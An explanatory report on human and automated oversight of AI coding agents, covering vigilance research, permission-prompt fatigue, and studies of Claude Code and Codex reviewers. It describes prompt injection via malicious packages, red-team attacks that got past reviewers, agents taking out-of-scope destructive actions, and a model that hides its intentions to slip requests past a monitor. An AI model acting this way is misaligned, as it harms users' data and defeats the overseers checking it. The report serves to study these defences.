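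The newer probe-trial experiments had some success with a similar idea. Searchers occasionally got a trial with a known target and then learned whether they had answered correctly. They missed fewer rare targets afterwards, but the benefit was largest for the kind of target that appeared most often in the probes. A company could similarly plant fake dangerous requests among its permission prompts, but its developers might mainly learn to recognise the fakes. Bainbridge also objected that raising the failure rate artificially would make operators stop trusting the system.

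People miss very rare items even more often. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs used data from millions of searches in a baggage-screening game. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players had less practice at recognising the rarest items, which may account for part of the gap. Someone approving an agent's commands would also have less practice at recognising the rarest harmful ones.

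### Losing track of the situation

Situation awareness is a person's up-to-date understanding of what is happening and what it means. Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested how it changes when an expert system, a program that makes or recommends decisions, handles a navigation task. When the system failed, lower awareness was associated with slower decisions. People lost less awareness when they kept more control over the task. The researchers thought the most likely cause was the move from active to passive processing, in which people can follow a recommended route without working through the information they would need to choose one themselves.

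Whether keeping a person involved helps depends on which part of the task they do. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, divided a control task into watching the displays, generating options, choosing one and carrying it out. Thirty people tried different ways of sharing this work with a computer. In normal running they benefited most when the computer carried out the actions, but those who had no part in carrying them out recovered worse when the computer failed. When the computer chose among the options, people had *higher* awareness and less work to do. Performance was worse when the person and the computer generated options together than when either did it alone.

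This complicates the obvious advice to plan with the agent and let it write the code. A shared plan may help the developer catch a misunderstanding early, as it did with the refund emails, but may not prepare them to repair the code later. However, the control task was very different from programming, and a developer usually has much more time to recover.

A short period of automation may not harm people's ability to do a task by hand afterward. In another experiment in the 1992 report, people did three tasks by hand for ten minutes, had one of them automated for ten, and then returned to doing all three. They reported only 25% to 50% of the small deviations the researchers had planted in the automated task, but their performance was not significantly worse when they took it back.

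### Repeated warnings

Habituation is a weakening response to something that recurs. The resulting decline in attention to permission prompts is called approval fatigue. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, measured habituation over a five-day working week with brain scans and eye tracking. People paid less attention to security warnings the more often they saw them. Their attention partly recovered between days, and it fell much less if the warnings kept changing appearance.

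The researchers followed this with a three-week field experiment on permission warnings for mobile apps. People heeded the warnings less as the weeks passed, and again the decline was smaller when the design varied. This setting is closer to a developer's situation than a brain scanner is, because people saw the warnings while trying to install apps they wanted. But a phone user installs only a few apps, while a coding agent may send dozens of prompts in a day.

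Some people never pay attention to begin with. Felt and colleagues (2012), in *Android Permissions*, surveyed 308 Android users and observed another 25. In both groups, 17% paid attention to permissions while installing an app. Only 3% of the survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions mean. The study didn't follow people over time, so it can't separate habituation from a lack of understanding. The difference matters because changing a prompt's appearance may regain someone's attention but won't help them understand an unfamiliar command.

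### The cost of switching

Each prompt also takes attention away from what the person was doing. *Resumption strategies for interrupted programming tasks* (Parnin and Rugaber, 2011) analysed about 10,000 recorded programming sessions. Programmers returning to their work began editing within a minute only about a tenth of the time. They usually looked around the code first to find their place again.

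People can also keep thinking about a previous task after they switch to a new one. *Why is it so hard to do my work?* (Leroy, 2009) reports two experiments in which people had difficulty putting an unfinished task out of mind, which made them do worse on the next one. Finishing the first task prevented this only if they had finished it under time pressure. A developer who leaves an agent running has, in a sense, left a task unfinished, and may read a colleague's design document less well as a result. Nobody in Leroy's experiments had delegated the first task, so it's unclear how strong the effect would be for that developer.

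At worst, people never resume the interrupted task. In *Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People*, McFarlane (2002) recounts how an air traffic controller interrupted a Northwest Airlines crew at Detroit during their preflight checklist. The crew never returned to the checklist, took off without setting the flaps properly, and crashed.

McFarlane's own experiment compared four ways of timing an interruption. The 36 participants played a video game in which they moved stretcher-bearers to catch people jumping from a building. Every four-and-a-half-minute round had 59 jumpers and 80 interruptions. Each interruption was a small puzzle about matching colours or shapes, and the game kept running behind it.

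- **Immediate:** the puzzle covered the game as soon as it arrived.
- **Negotiated:** a brief flash announced the puzzle, and the player decided when to open it.
- **Mediated:** the software held puzzles back while there were many jumpers on the screen.
- **Scheduled:** all waiting puzzles appeared together every 25 seconds.

| Aim | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|
| Saving the most jumpers | Negotiated | Scheduled |
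| Answering puzzles correctly | Any but immediate | Immediate |
| Answering puzzles promptly | Immediate | Scheduled and negotiated |
| Answering all the puzzles | Immediate and mediated | Scheduled and negotiated |
| Switching between tasks least often | Scheduled | Immediate |

One player saved 80 of 118 jumpers over two rounds without interruptions, 65 when interruptions were negotiated, 46 when they were immediate or mediated, and 39 when they were scheduled. McFarlane recommends negotiated interruptions, or immediate ones when small delays in handling them are critical.

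About half the players (17) preferred negotiation, but nine ranked it third or last of the four options, so one setting is unlikely to suit everyone. People also seem to be poor judges of how well they handle interruptions. McFarlane asked the players beforehand about their skill and experience with interruptions, and their answers did not correlate strongly with how well they did.

The scheduled method may have done so badly because the game couldn't pause. A player who spent several seconds on puzzles lost everyone who fell in the meantime. A document doesn't change while a developer answers a prompt, and a coding agent usually waits too. Checking all the agents every half hour could therefore work better in an office than it did in the game, though it would leave more agents idle. The mediated method judged workload only by counting jumpers, so software with a better measure might improve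 on it.

### Predictions for coding agents

None of these experiments involved coding agents, but they lead to some fairly specific expectations about the developers who supervise them.

1. A developer doing other work during a turn will miss errors that they would have caught by watching only the agent. An agent with a steady success rate will make this worse than an erratic one.
2. As agents request dangerous actions less often, users will approve a larger share of the dangerous requests, even if the total number they approve falls.
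3. When an agent's work fails, a developer who did part of the coding will find the cause faster than one who only approved a plan.
4. Users will read similar-looking prompts less carefully as the day goes on, and recover somewhat overnight.
5. Prompts that block the screen will get quick answers with more mistakes in them. Prompts that wait for the user will get better answers and keep more agents idle.
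6. Developers who mainly supervise will become slower at diagnosing faults themselves, and newcomers may not learn to do it.

The second prediction applies better to permission prompts than to finished code. Agents still fail often on long tasks, so a reviewer who expects a large change to contain a mistake will often be right. Harmful commands are presumably much rarer, and a user approves each prompt in seconds, much as a baggage screener clears each bag.

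Coding also avoids some of the difficulties of a control room. Nobody has to watch a coding agent for half an hour at a time, because a reviewer can read the finished change later, and more than once. If the agent worked in a sandbox, the developer can discard the change and start again, which is close to the easy shutdown that Bainbridge described. But a command that deletes customer records or releases software is more like a fault in an aircraft, which can't be shut down in flight.

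Tests can do much of the monitoring, as alarms do in a plant. But a plant alarm can be set to a gauge's known safe range, while no one may have specified what a receipt should show for a customer with no time zone on file. The ticket company's agent also wrote the test for its own repair. If the agent misunderstood the problem, the test may contain the same misunderstanding and pass, leaving a developer who relies on tests little reason to look further.

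## Approving actions: people compared with automated reviewers

Researchers can use permission prompts to test these predictions fairly directly, by inserting a dangerous command among harmless ones and recording who approves it. Anthropic paid for such a test before it made auto mode the default for most Claude Code users. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) compares the commands blocked by people with those blocked by the automated reviewer, a separate AI model.

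### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about their answers to permission prompts. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

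The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers approved and all but six of the 143 that they blocked.

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and the reviewer would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), only six more than the reviewer alone. The testers caught 5% of the 116 commands that the reviewer missed and 15% of those it caught. If the two had made unrelated mistakes, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116. The commands that the reviewer missed were apparently harder for people to spot as well, which makes people a weak backup for it. The combined figure assumes that testers would have been just as careful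 if they had known a model was also checking, but the research on complacency suggests they would have been less careful.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated reviewer's rate stayed flat. This fits the earlier findings on habituation, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker and less careful from the start. Fatigue can't be the main reason testers missed dangerous commands, since they let about 83% through even early on. Turan's simulated reviewer caught everything when fresh, and its rate never fell below 20%, which is still higher than the testers' early rate.

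In the earlier example of a risky command on the ticket company's customer database, asking a perfect reviewer saved 12 minutes of expected repair work. A human reviewer who catches 13.6% of mistakes would save 1.6 minutes, and one who catches 5% would save 36 seconds, but the interruption takes five minutes. An automated reviewer that catches 89% would save nearly 11 minutes and interrupt nobody, unless it blocked a harmless command by mistake.

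### Limits of the experiment

The testers weren't working on their own projects, and developers have more reason to read a command when their own data is at stake. Knowing they were being evaluated may have made the testers more careful than usual, or it may have convinced them that nothing in the test environment mattered. It's also unclear how much programming they did, because Anthropic calls them professional testers in the text and developers in a chart caption.

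Anthropic gives no rate of false blocks for either side of this experiment, and a reviewer that blocked every command would have scored 100%. The commands were also clearly dangerous, so the result may not hold for commands whose danger depends on what the user wanted. Chance is a minor concern with 1,053 people, but a bigger one is that Anthropic sells the product that came out ahead.

In a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep an agent safe, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got past auto mode. Willison also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about resisting attacks. The biggest worry for Willison is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. For example, instructions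 in a malicious software package could describe stealing data as a routine step in running the tests. Willison doubts that any version of auto mode could stop that, and would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

### Experiments with better human results

People did much better in two smaller experiments outside programming. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers each judge 12 requests from an agent that handled email, documents and purchasing. Half the requests were unsafe, often because of something the agent had done several steps earlier. In one, the agent asked to send an approved auditor a file that it had filled with raw invoice data the user had said not to share.

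With a conventional prompt, people blocked 45% of the unsafe requests. With a prompt that restated the user's limits and explained the combined effect of the action and the earlier steps, they blocked 76%, but they took 33 seconds instead of 16 and refused slightly more legitimate requests. People who got the same facts as a chronological list blocked 67.5%, so most of the improvement came from having the facts. The difference between 67.5% and 76% could be due to chance.

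Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases (*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*). Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the task. One group had to decide whether to approve each action, and blocked 59.6% of those seven on average. For a second group, a model approved eight actions itself and referred the other ten to the person, including all seven that went beyond the task. This group blocked 53.9% of the seven on average.

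| Who reviewed, and how | Bad requests among those shown | Bad requests they blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Paid coding testers | One per session | 13.6% |
| Volunteers, conventional prompt | 50% | 45.0% |
| Volunteers, consequences spelled out | 50% | 75.8% |
| Non-programmers, every action | 39% | 59.6% |
| Non-programmers, only actions a model had flagged | 70% | 53.9% |

The coding testers had the fewest bad requests to find and missed the largest share of them, as expected from the research on rare targets. But the studies also differed in their people, tasks and prompts, and Yan's participants did no better when a model had filtered out most of the legitimate requests. Yan's participants may also have been happy with some of the actions they approved. Among those who saw every request, 88% let the agent phone the airport to confirm the flight, while 21% let it announce the trip publicly.

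If Yan's model had been able to block actions itself, it would have blocked all seven, but also three of the 11 that the task required. Giving people the final say on everything it flagged removed most of that protection.

Writing rules in advance didn't help either. A third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Overall, they blocked only about 40% of the overreaching actions.

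### From boundary to reviewer to user

The automated reviewers in Claude Code and Codex can block an action without asking the user, who usually has to step in only when the agent can't find another way. In Codex, the reviewer gets a request only when the agent needs to leave the sandbox, for example to reach a blocked website. If the reviewer approves, the action runs. Otherwise, the agent gets the reason and an instruction to find a safer way or stop and ask the user.

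Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate this with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI.

- 9,280 actions stayed within the sandbox and ran without review.
- 720 needed to cross the boundary and went to the reviewer.
- The reviewer approved 713 of those and denied seven.
- After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

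With manual approval, the user would have had to answer 720 prompts instead of three questions. Trębacz and colleagues note that the ratios depend on the work and the sandbox settings. The counts also don't show how many of the 713 approvals were right.

Claude Code's auto mode doesn't require a sandbox, though users can add one. The *permission modes* page of Anthropic's Claude Code manual lists the steps the software takes, in order, to handle an action.

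1. The user's own rules apply first and can allow an action, forbid it or force a prompt. Auto mode suspends rules broad enough to let almost any command run.
2. Reading files and editing files in the project folder usually go ahead without review. Some protected files are exceptions.
3. Nearly everything else goes to the reviewer, including most shell commands and network requests.
4. If the reviewer blocks the action, the agent gets the reason and looks for another way.

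Auto mode would probably have saved the ticket developer most of the five minutes that the agent spent waiting for permission to download a library. But it wouldn't have stopped the unwanted change to the sales report, because the reviewer doesn't check edits inside the project folder. For the same reason, the reviewer wouldn't have enforced the instruction to leave the payment code alone if the agent had edited the file.

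### What the reviewer gets to see

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a two-stage reviewer. A fast first check gives a yes or no and leans toward blocking. Only the actions it flags go to a second check, in which the model reasons before deciding. An action counts as authorized only if the user asked for it, and being useful for the user's goal isn't enough. For example, "Clean up my branches" doesn't authorize deleting a whole batch of them.

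The reviewer gets the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of the calls. The agent therefore can't use its explanations to talk the reviewer into approving something, and instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page can't reach the reviewer directly through the results. But if the agent tries to cancel a job on a shared computer, for example, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found the job's number in a search or guessed it. A separate scan checks the results for hidden instructions and warns the agent if it finds any.

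OpenAI made the opposite choice and gives its reviewer the tool results as well as the agent's visible messages. The code editor Cursor has its own Auto-review. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, describes how it works. Its reviewer can open files in the project, because the safety of a command that runs a script depends on what the script contains. The reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it checks, and about 7% of conversations are interrupted at least once.

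| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions that go to the reviewer | Most shell commands and network requests, and edits outside the project folder | Requests to cross the sandbox boundary |
| Information for the reviewer | User's messages, most tool calls, the project's standing instructions | User's messages, agent's visible messages, tool calls and their results |
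| After repeated blocks | Permission prompts return after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | The turn stops after 3 in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews |
| If the user disagrees with a block | The user can approve the action so that the agent may retry it | The user can approve one retry, but the reviewer checks it again and may still deny it |

The limits on repeated blocks keep an agent from trying one variation after another until something gets through. They also return control to a person when something may be wrong. In Claude Code, approving the next prompt turns auto mode back on, so a user who approves it without checking undoes the safeguard. Unattended runs often have nobody to prompt. In that case, according to Anthropic, the blocked action doesn't run and the agent continues with the rest of its work.

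In Claude Code, a user's approval in conversation has to be specific to clear a block. "You can force-push" isn't enough to let the agent overwrite the history of a shared branch, because it doesn't name the branch. A specific approval normally covers only that one action.

### Missed dangers and false blocks

Both companies have published test results, though on different sets of actions, so the numbers don't rank the products.

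| Reviewer | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 52 real actions that went beyond the request | Missed 17% |
| Claude Code | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside | Missed 5.7% |
| Claude Code | 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents | Blocked 0.4% of harmless actions |
| Codex | Synthetic actions that went beyond the request | Missed 9.7% |
| Codex | Synthetic prompt injections | Missed 0.7% |
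| Codex | Real requests that OpenAI users had approved | Blocked 0.9% |

The 17% miss rate is the most relevant figure for everyday use, because the agents really attempted those actions while trying to help. But the sample had only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The sample also excludes actions that nobody noticed, because Anthropic drew the cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. In one case, the user had asked the agent to clean up a pull request but had said nothing about overwriting its history.

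The two-stage design misses somewhat more actions than its first check alone would, but it blocks fewer harmless ones. The first check alone missed 6.6% of the 52 actions and blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. At that rate, a user with 200 harmless actions a day would have 17 of them blocked, compared with about one under the full system.

Even if a reviewer rarely blocks harmless actions, most of its blocks can be mistaken. Suppose an agent attempts ten dangerous actions for every 10,000 harmless ones. A reviewer with Claude Code's rates would block eight of the dangerous actions and 40 of the harmless ones, so five out of six blocks would be wrong. Most false blocks do little harm because the agent usually just tries another way, but they would be hard to tolerate if each one stopped the work.

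Trębacz and colleagues calculated their 0.9% rate from requests that users had approved. People approve requests readily, so some of those denials may have been correct. Their figure for prompt injection also covers only three kinds of attack, such as uploading data to an outside site. When they include deletion and tampering with data, the miss rate rises to 9.8%, mostly because the reviewer rated the actions as not serious enough to block.

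Apollo Research, an AI safety startup, spent two weeks looking for attacks that auto mode would miss. After Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, its miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic had never seen some of those attacks, so the improvement came from more than patching known cases.

Anthropic also commissioned another firm, Trajectory Labs, to compare how often prompt-injection attacks succeeded. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.8% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. The Claude result is weak evidence for the reviewer, though, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even without it. The difference was much larger for GPT-5.6 Sol, against which 19% of attacks succeeded with full access and no review. OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review by the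 time Anthropic published these results.

### Limits that the user never stated

Independent tests with vague requests produced far worse results. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave Claude Code 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs and cleaning up old files, and deliberately left the permitted scope or the risk unclear. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went beyond what the researchers counted as authorized. More than a third of all the actions that changed something were edits to project files, which did not go to the reviewer. Of the out-of-scope actions that did, the reviewer missed 70%, and it blocked 32% of the legitimate ones. Ji and colleagues don't think this contradicts Anthropic's 17%, since the tasks were so different.

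In November 2026, Yang, Zhou and colleagues tested newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, along with a third coding agent, Qwen Code, on the same tasks (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*). Claude Code's automated reviewer approved 54% of out-of-scope actions, Codex's approved 93% and Qwen Code's approved 80%. None of the three blocked out-of-scope actions at a significantly different rate from authorized ones.

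Yang and colleagues then looked at what information the reviewers had. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. According to the benchmark's answer key, the agent may delete only the user's own files, but the request doesn't mention that. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. The researchers added a sentence to each request to state the limits, then submitted the same actions for review again.

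| | Out-of-scope actions approved: original request | With limits stated | Authorized actions blocked: original request | With limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

(The rates for the original requests differ slightly from those in the live runs because the reviewers don't always give the same answer twice.)

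Using a stronger model as the reviewer didn't reliably help. With Codex, the stronger model approved 82 of the 84 out-of-scope actions, compared with 77 for the usual model. Claude Code's misses dropped from ten to one out of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to do the second check, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of tasks, the number of authorized actions Claude Code blocked rose from 23 to 134 out of 224.

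It is debatable whether a reviewer makes a mistake by approving something the user never ruled out, but the approval can still lead to a colleague's files being deleted. This is the one kind of decision in which users have a clear advantage, because they know whose files they meant. Neither study tested people, so it's uncertain how often users would apply that knowledge when the prompt appeared. The experiment with 1,053 testers doesn't show this either, because anyone could recognize the danger in its commands without knowing the user's intentions.

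Stating the limits also improved the agents' own behaviour. When Yang and colleagues reran all 128 tasks with each of the three agents, adding one sentence at the start to state the limits, none of the agents proposed an out-of-scope action. The added sentence helped more than any change to the reviewer. However, the researchers took these sentences from the benchmark's answers, so they were complete and correct, but real users would leave some limits out.

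Claude Code's reviewer finds instructions such as "don't push" by rereading the conversation, so a stated limit can also get lost when the software compresses a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for anything that must never happen.

An automated reviewer may recognize a limit without enforcing it. In one run with the limits stated, Codex's reviewer rated 30 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorized but only moderately risky, and approved 16 of them. Most of its stated reasons mentioned that the action was small or reversible.

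### Flagged sessions from ordinary use

Anthropic also studied real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts whose owners had agreed to share data. A model graded each session on how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant something on the scale of deleting rows from a production database, which holds the live data a business runs on. Anthropic found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Manual approval also did worse at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

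Unlike the testers, these people were doing real work and had something to lose. But the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they don't give the risk per session. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions of each kind, and the safety systems flagged 1,000 of the manual ones and 3,000 of the auto ones. Then 63 manual sessions and 72 auto sessions would contain serious harm, and auto mode would be slightly more dangerous despite its lower percentage. We can't tell which mode is more dangerous without knowing how many sessions of each kind there were and what share the systems flagged.

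Users also chose their own approval mode. Someone changing a live database may have kept manual approval on because the work was risky, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. Many manual users have rules that let some commands run without a prompt, so a person may never have seen the harmful action. The flagged sessions are consistent with the experiment, but they are much weaker evidence that automated review prevents harm.

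### Where the developers advise caution

Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise turn off all permission checks, but arguably a step backward for those who check every action carefully. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. None of the experiments measured how well an experienced developer would do with a few such decisions a day, plenty of time and a good explanation of each one.

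Trębacz and colleagues report that both human and automated attackers found ways to mislead Codex's reviewer into approving commands, and they don't expect such systems ever to give firm guarantees. They also warn that Auto-review isn't a defence against a model that hides its intentions. Such a model could write a request that looks harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, which the reviewer doesn't monitor.

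## Checking finished work: what people miss

A coding agent can run only safe commands and still produce the wrong result, such as a receipt with the wrong date. Somebody has to judge the finished code, often after every test has passed.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three meanings of "oversight". Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they checked. Behavioral oversight is what they observably did, such as reading the code, running it or questioning the agent. Effective oversight is whether they found and fixed what was wrong. The researchers measured all three on the same tasks and found that perceived and behavioral oversight were poor indicators of effective oversight.

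### Six tasks, two silent defects

Thirty-six people aged 19 to 35 each did six short Python tasks with a coding agent. Twenty-three rated their Python skills as intermediate, seven as advanced and six as beginner. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In another two, it failed the supplied tests, and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two, it passed the tests but contained a silent defect. Participants had to pass the tests before submitting a solution, but were warned in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functionality. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and ask the agent about it.

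One task was to total each member's charges from a list of approved, refunded and cancelled amounts. The agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge wouldn't necessarily expose the error. Testing one charge with an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

| Task | Silent defect | Resolved | Mean confidence (1–5) |
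|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping classes in each room | Also merged back-to-back classes | 1 of 12 | 4.1 |
| List who attended each class | Dropped people who attended more than one class | 3 of 12 | 4.1 |
| Report each machine's current status | Kept the first reading instead of the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.0 |
| Put a waiting list in order | Kept a member's first-listed request instead of the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.3 |
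| Merge duplicate tags | Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags | 6 of 12 | 3.8 |
| Total each member's charges | Ignored refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.5 |

Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39%. That average depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. It would have been about 8% if all six defects had been like the first in the table, and 75% if all six had been like the last. The experiment is good evidence that people miss many silent defects, but it doesn't establish a general miss rate.

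### Confidence, time and skill

People were usually confident in the solution even when they had missed a defect. In 34 of the 43 such cases (79%), they rated their confidence that it met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had resolved the defect.

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) reports similar results from a larger experiment. Eighty-six Python programmers judged AI-written assertions, which are statements in the code about what should be true at that point. They judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, with similar confidence in both. Explanations in plain English didn't help overall. This suggests that reading an agent's own statements of what its code should do is an unreliable way to check the code.

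Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative than their ratings of confidence, but only for comparing one person's work across tasks. Sixteen people resolved one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves almost a full point more thorough on the task where they succeeded. People who generally gave high ratings didn't generally check more than people who gave low ones, so a manager couldn't use the ratings to compare two reviewers. Participants gave the ratings after finishing, so finding a bug may itself have made them feel thorough.

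People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. The easiest defect to find was in the task with the shortest average time, so the difference doesn't come from harder tasks taking longer. Part of it must be time spent fixing the defects. If all of it were extra checking, each agent would need 10.8 minutes of attention instead of 5.8, which would cut the fan-out from 4.4 agents to 2.9 with 20-minute turns.

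People with more skill in Python resolved more of their silent defects. Beginners resolved 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. People who often delegated multistep work to AI were not detectably more thorough or more successful than those who seldom did. The beginner and advanced groups were small, but the pattern fits Bainbridge's argument that supervising a machine takes the same skills as doing its work.

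### Where the checking stopped

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did some checking beyond running the required tests. Dissanayake and colleagues reconstructed what participants did from their messages to the agent, their own test runs and their edits, and used this to identify the stage at which each of the 43 misses occurred.

| What happened | Missed defects |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required tests | 6 |
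| Checked in a general way, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to check its code | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognize it | 5 |
| Recognized the defect but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |

More than half the misses came from general checks. For the ticket company's receipts, a check of this kind would be to run all the tests again, while a relevant one would be to print a receipt for a customer with no time zone on file. Thinking of that customer is most of the work. Of the 35 cases in which participants produced evidence that could reveal the defect, they went on to resolve 26. (They resolved two more defects in other ways, including one by reading the code.)

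In interviews afterwards, one participant said they had assumed the solution was correct because the tests passed. Another had copied the instructions to the agent and told it to handle unusual cases, leaving the agent to work out what those cases were. A participant who did find a defect had noticed that the supplied example never mixed upper and lower case, tried mixed-case input, and saw the code fail.

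The researchers also interviewed 12 regular AI users before the experiment, who said they checked less when the stakes were low, when they were in a hurry, or when the AI had been doing well. Some did this knowingly, and one called it a problem of discipline, not awareness. Others realized they were doing it only after something had gone wrong. They also described long exchanges with an agent in which they did little more than answer "yes" or "no" or report that something still didn't work, though they would look very involved in a log of the session.

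Participants resolved 28% of silent defects in their first three tasks and 51% in their last three, which they did after seeing how their earlier solutions had really performed. They did extra checks in about 92% of cases both before and after this feedback, but afterwards the checks more often exposed the defect, and participants more often understood what they saw. One participant had started to suspect a trap in the questions. Practice with the tasks may explain some of the gain, since there was no comparison group without the feedback. Average confidence barely changed.

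### After a visible failure

An obvious failure might make people more careful on the next task. Several people interviewed before the experiment described something like this. One went back to verifying things after an AI cited an article that didn't exist.

The experiment gave mixed evidence. Participants resolved roughly 40% of silent defects whether the visible failure came earlier or later in the sequence. But when Dissanayake and colleagues looked at the exact order, they found that people resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, and only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The obvious interpretation is that one success is enough to make people relax again.

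The result is fragile, and the researchers call it suggestive. The 11 tasks came from six people, so one or two inattentive participants could account for much of the difference. It was barely significant (p = 0.046), in a study that made many comparisons. The two groups also had only two tasks in common, and detection ranged from 8% to 75% by task, so the difference could partly reflect which tasks each group had. It remained after the researchers adjusted for each task's average difficulty, but that adjustment is not very reliable with so few people.

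Fading vigilance also doesn't explain why detection fell as low as 9% on those 11 tasks. If extra vigilance had simply worn off, detection should have returned to its usual rate of about 40%, rather than falling below the rate for tasks with no warning at all. Detection straight after a failure was 50%, which isn't far above the usual rate, so most of the contrast comes from the unusually poor results on the 11 tasks.

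### Eye movements, heart rate and typing

If software could detect when a reviewer's attention has lapsed, it could prompt them to look again. Study participants wore eye-tracking glasses and a watch that recorded heart and breathing measures, but neither device reliably detected these lapses.

Across all participants, eyes settled on 147 points per minute when people resolved a defect and 167 when they missed it. But among the 16 people who resolved one defect and missed the other, the rate was about seven points per minute higher on the successful task. The first result probably reflected differences between people, so it is weak evidence about changes in anyone's attention. Eye movements are also ambiguous, because a person can look at a line of code for a long time without questioning it.

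The heart and breathing measures didn't differ between correct and defective code, or between defects that people resolved and those they missed. Arousal mostly declined as people settled into the session. The analysis averaged each measure over a whole task, which could hide a brief moment of alarm. The blood flow readings from the glasses were too noisy to use.

Typing was a more useful measure, but participants unexpectedly spent less time typing when they succeeded. They spent 62% of the time without typing on tasks where they resolved the defect, compared with 43% on tasks where they missed it. They may have been reading or thinking during the pauses, though they could also have been distracted. An employer who measured attention by keystrokes could rate the most careful reviewers as idle.

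### How tiring checking is

Telling people to check more has a downside. CHI 2026 map's *When Help Hurts* reviews a paper by Fan, Liu and colleagues, *When Help Hurts: Verification Load and Fatigue with AI Coding Assistants*. Sixty people did three Python tasks in the study, which compared code suggestions in the editor, a chat window, a more structured way of prompting, and no AI. The AI versions all used the same model, so differences between them came from the tool's design.

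In a study by Fan and colleagues, AI help reduced the workload, and people finished faster with more correct code. But stress and fatigue built up over the tasks, and the amount of checking partly explained the increase. The researchers estimated the amount of checking from failures, the time before the code first compiled, rewriting, pauses and switches. They didn't assign people to do more or less checking, so people who were already tired may have shown more of these signs. Counting pauses as a burden also fits poorly with the typing results above, in which pauses were associated with success. People may be checking the code during a pause, even if that checking tires them.

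*Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) found that AI help increased workload, regardless of code size or programmer experience. Participants had to understand code, and with AI help they also had to compare the AI's output with their own idea of how the code worked. The two findings are compatible because an AI that writes code takes a task away from the person, while one that explains code adds something to check. Reviewing an agent's finished work is more like understanding code than writing it, so an AI-written summary of a change may save less effort than it seems to.

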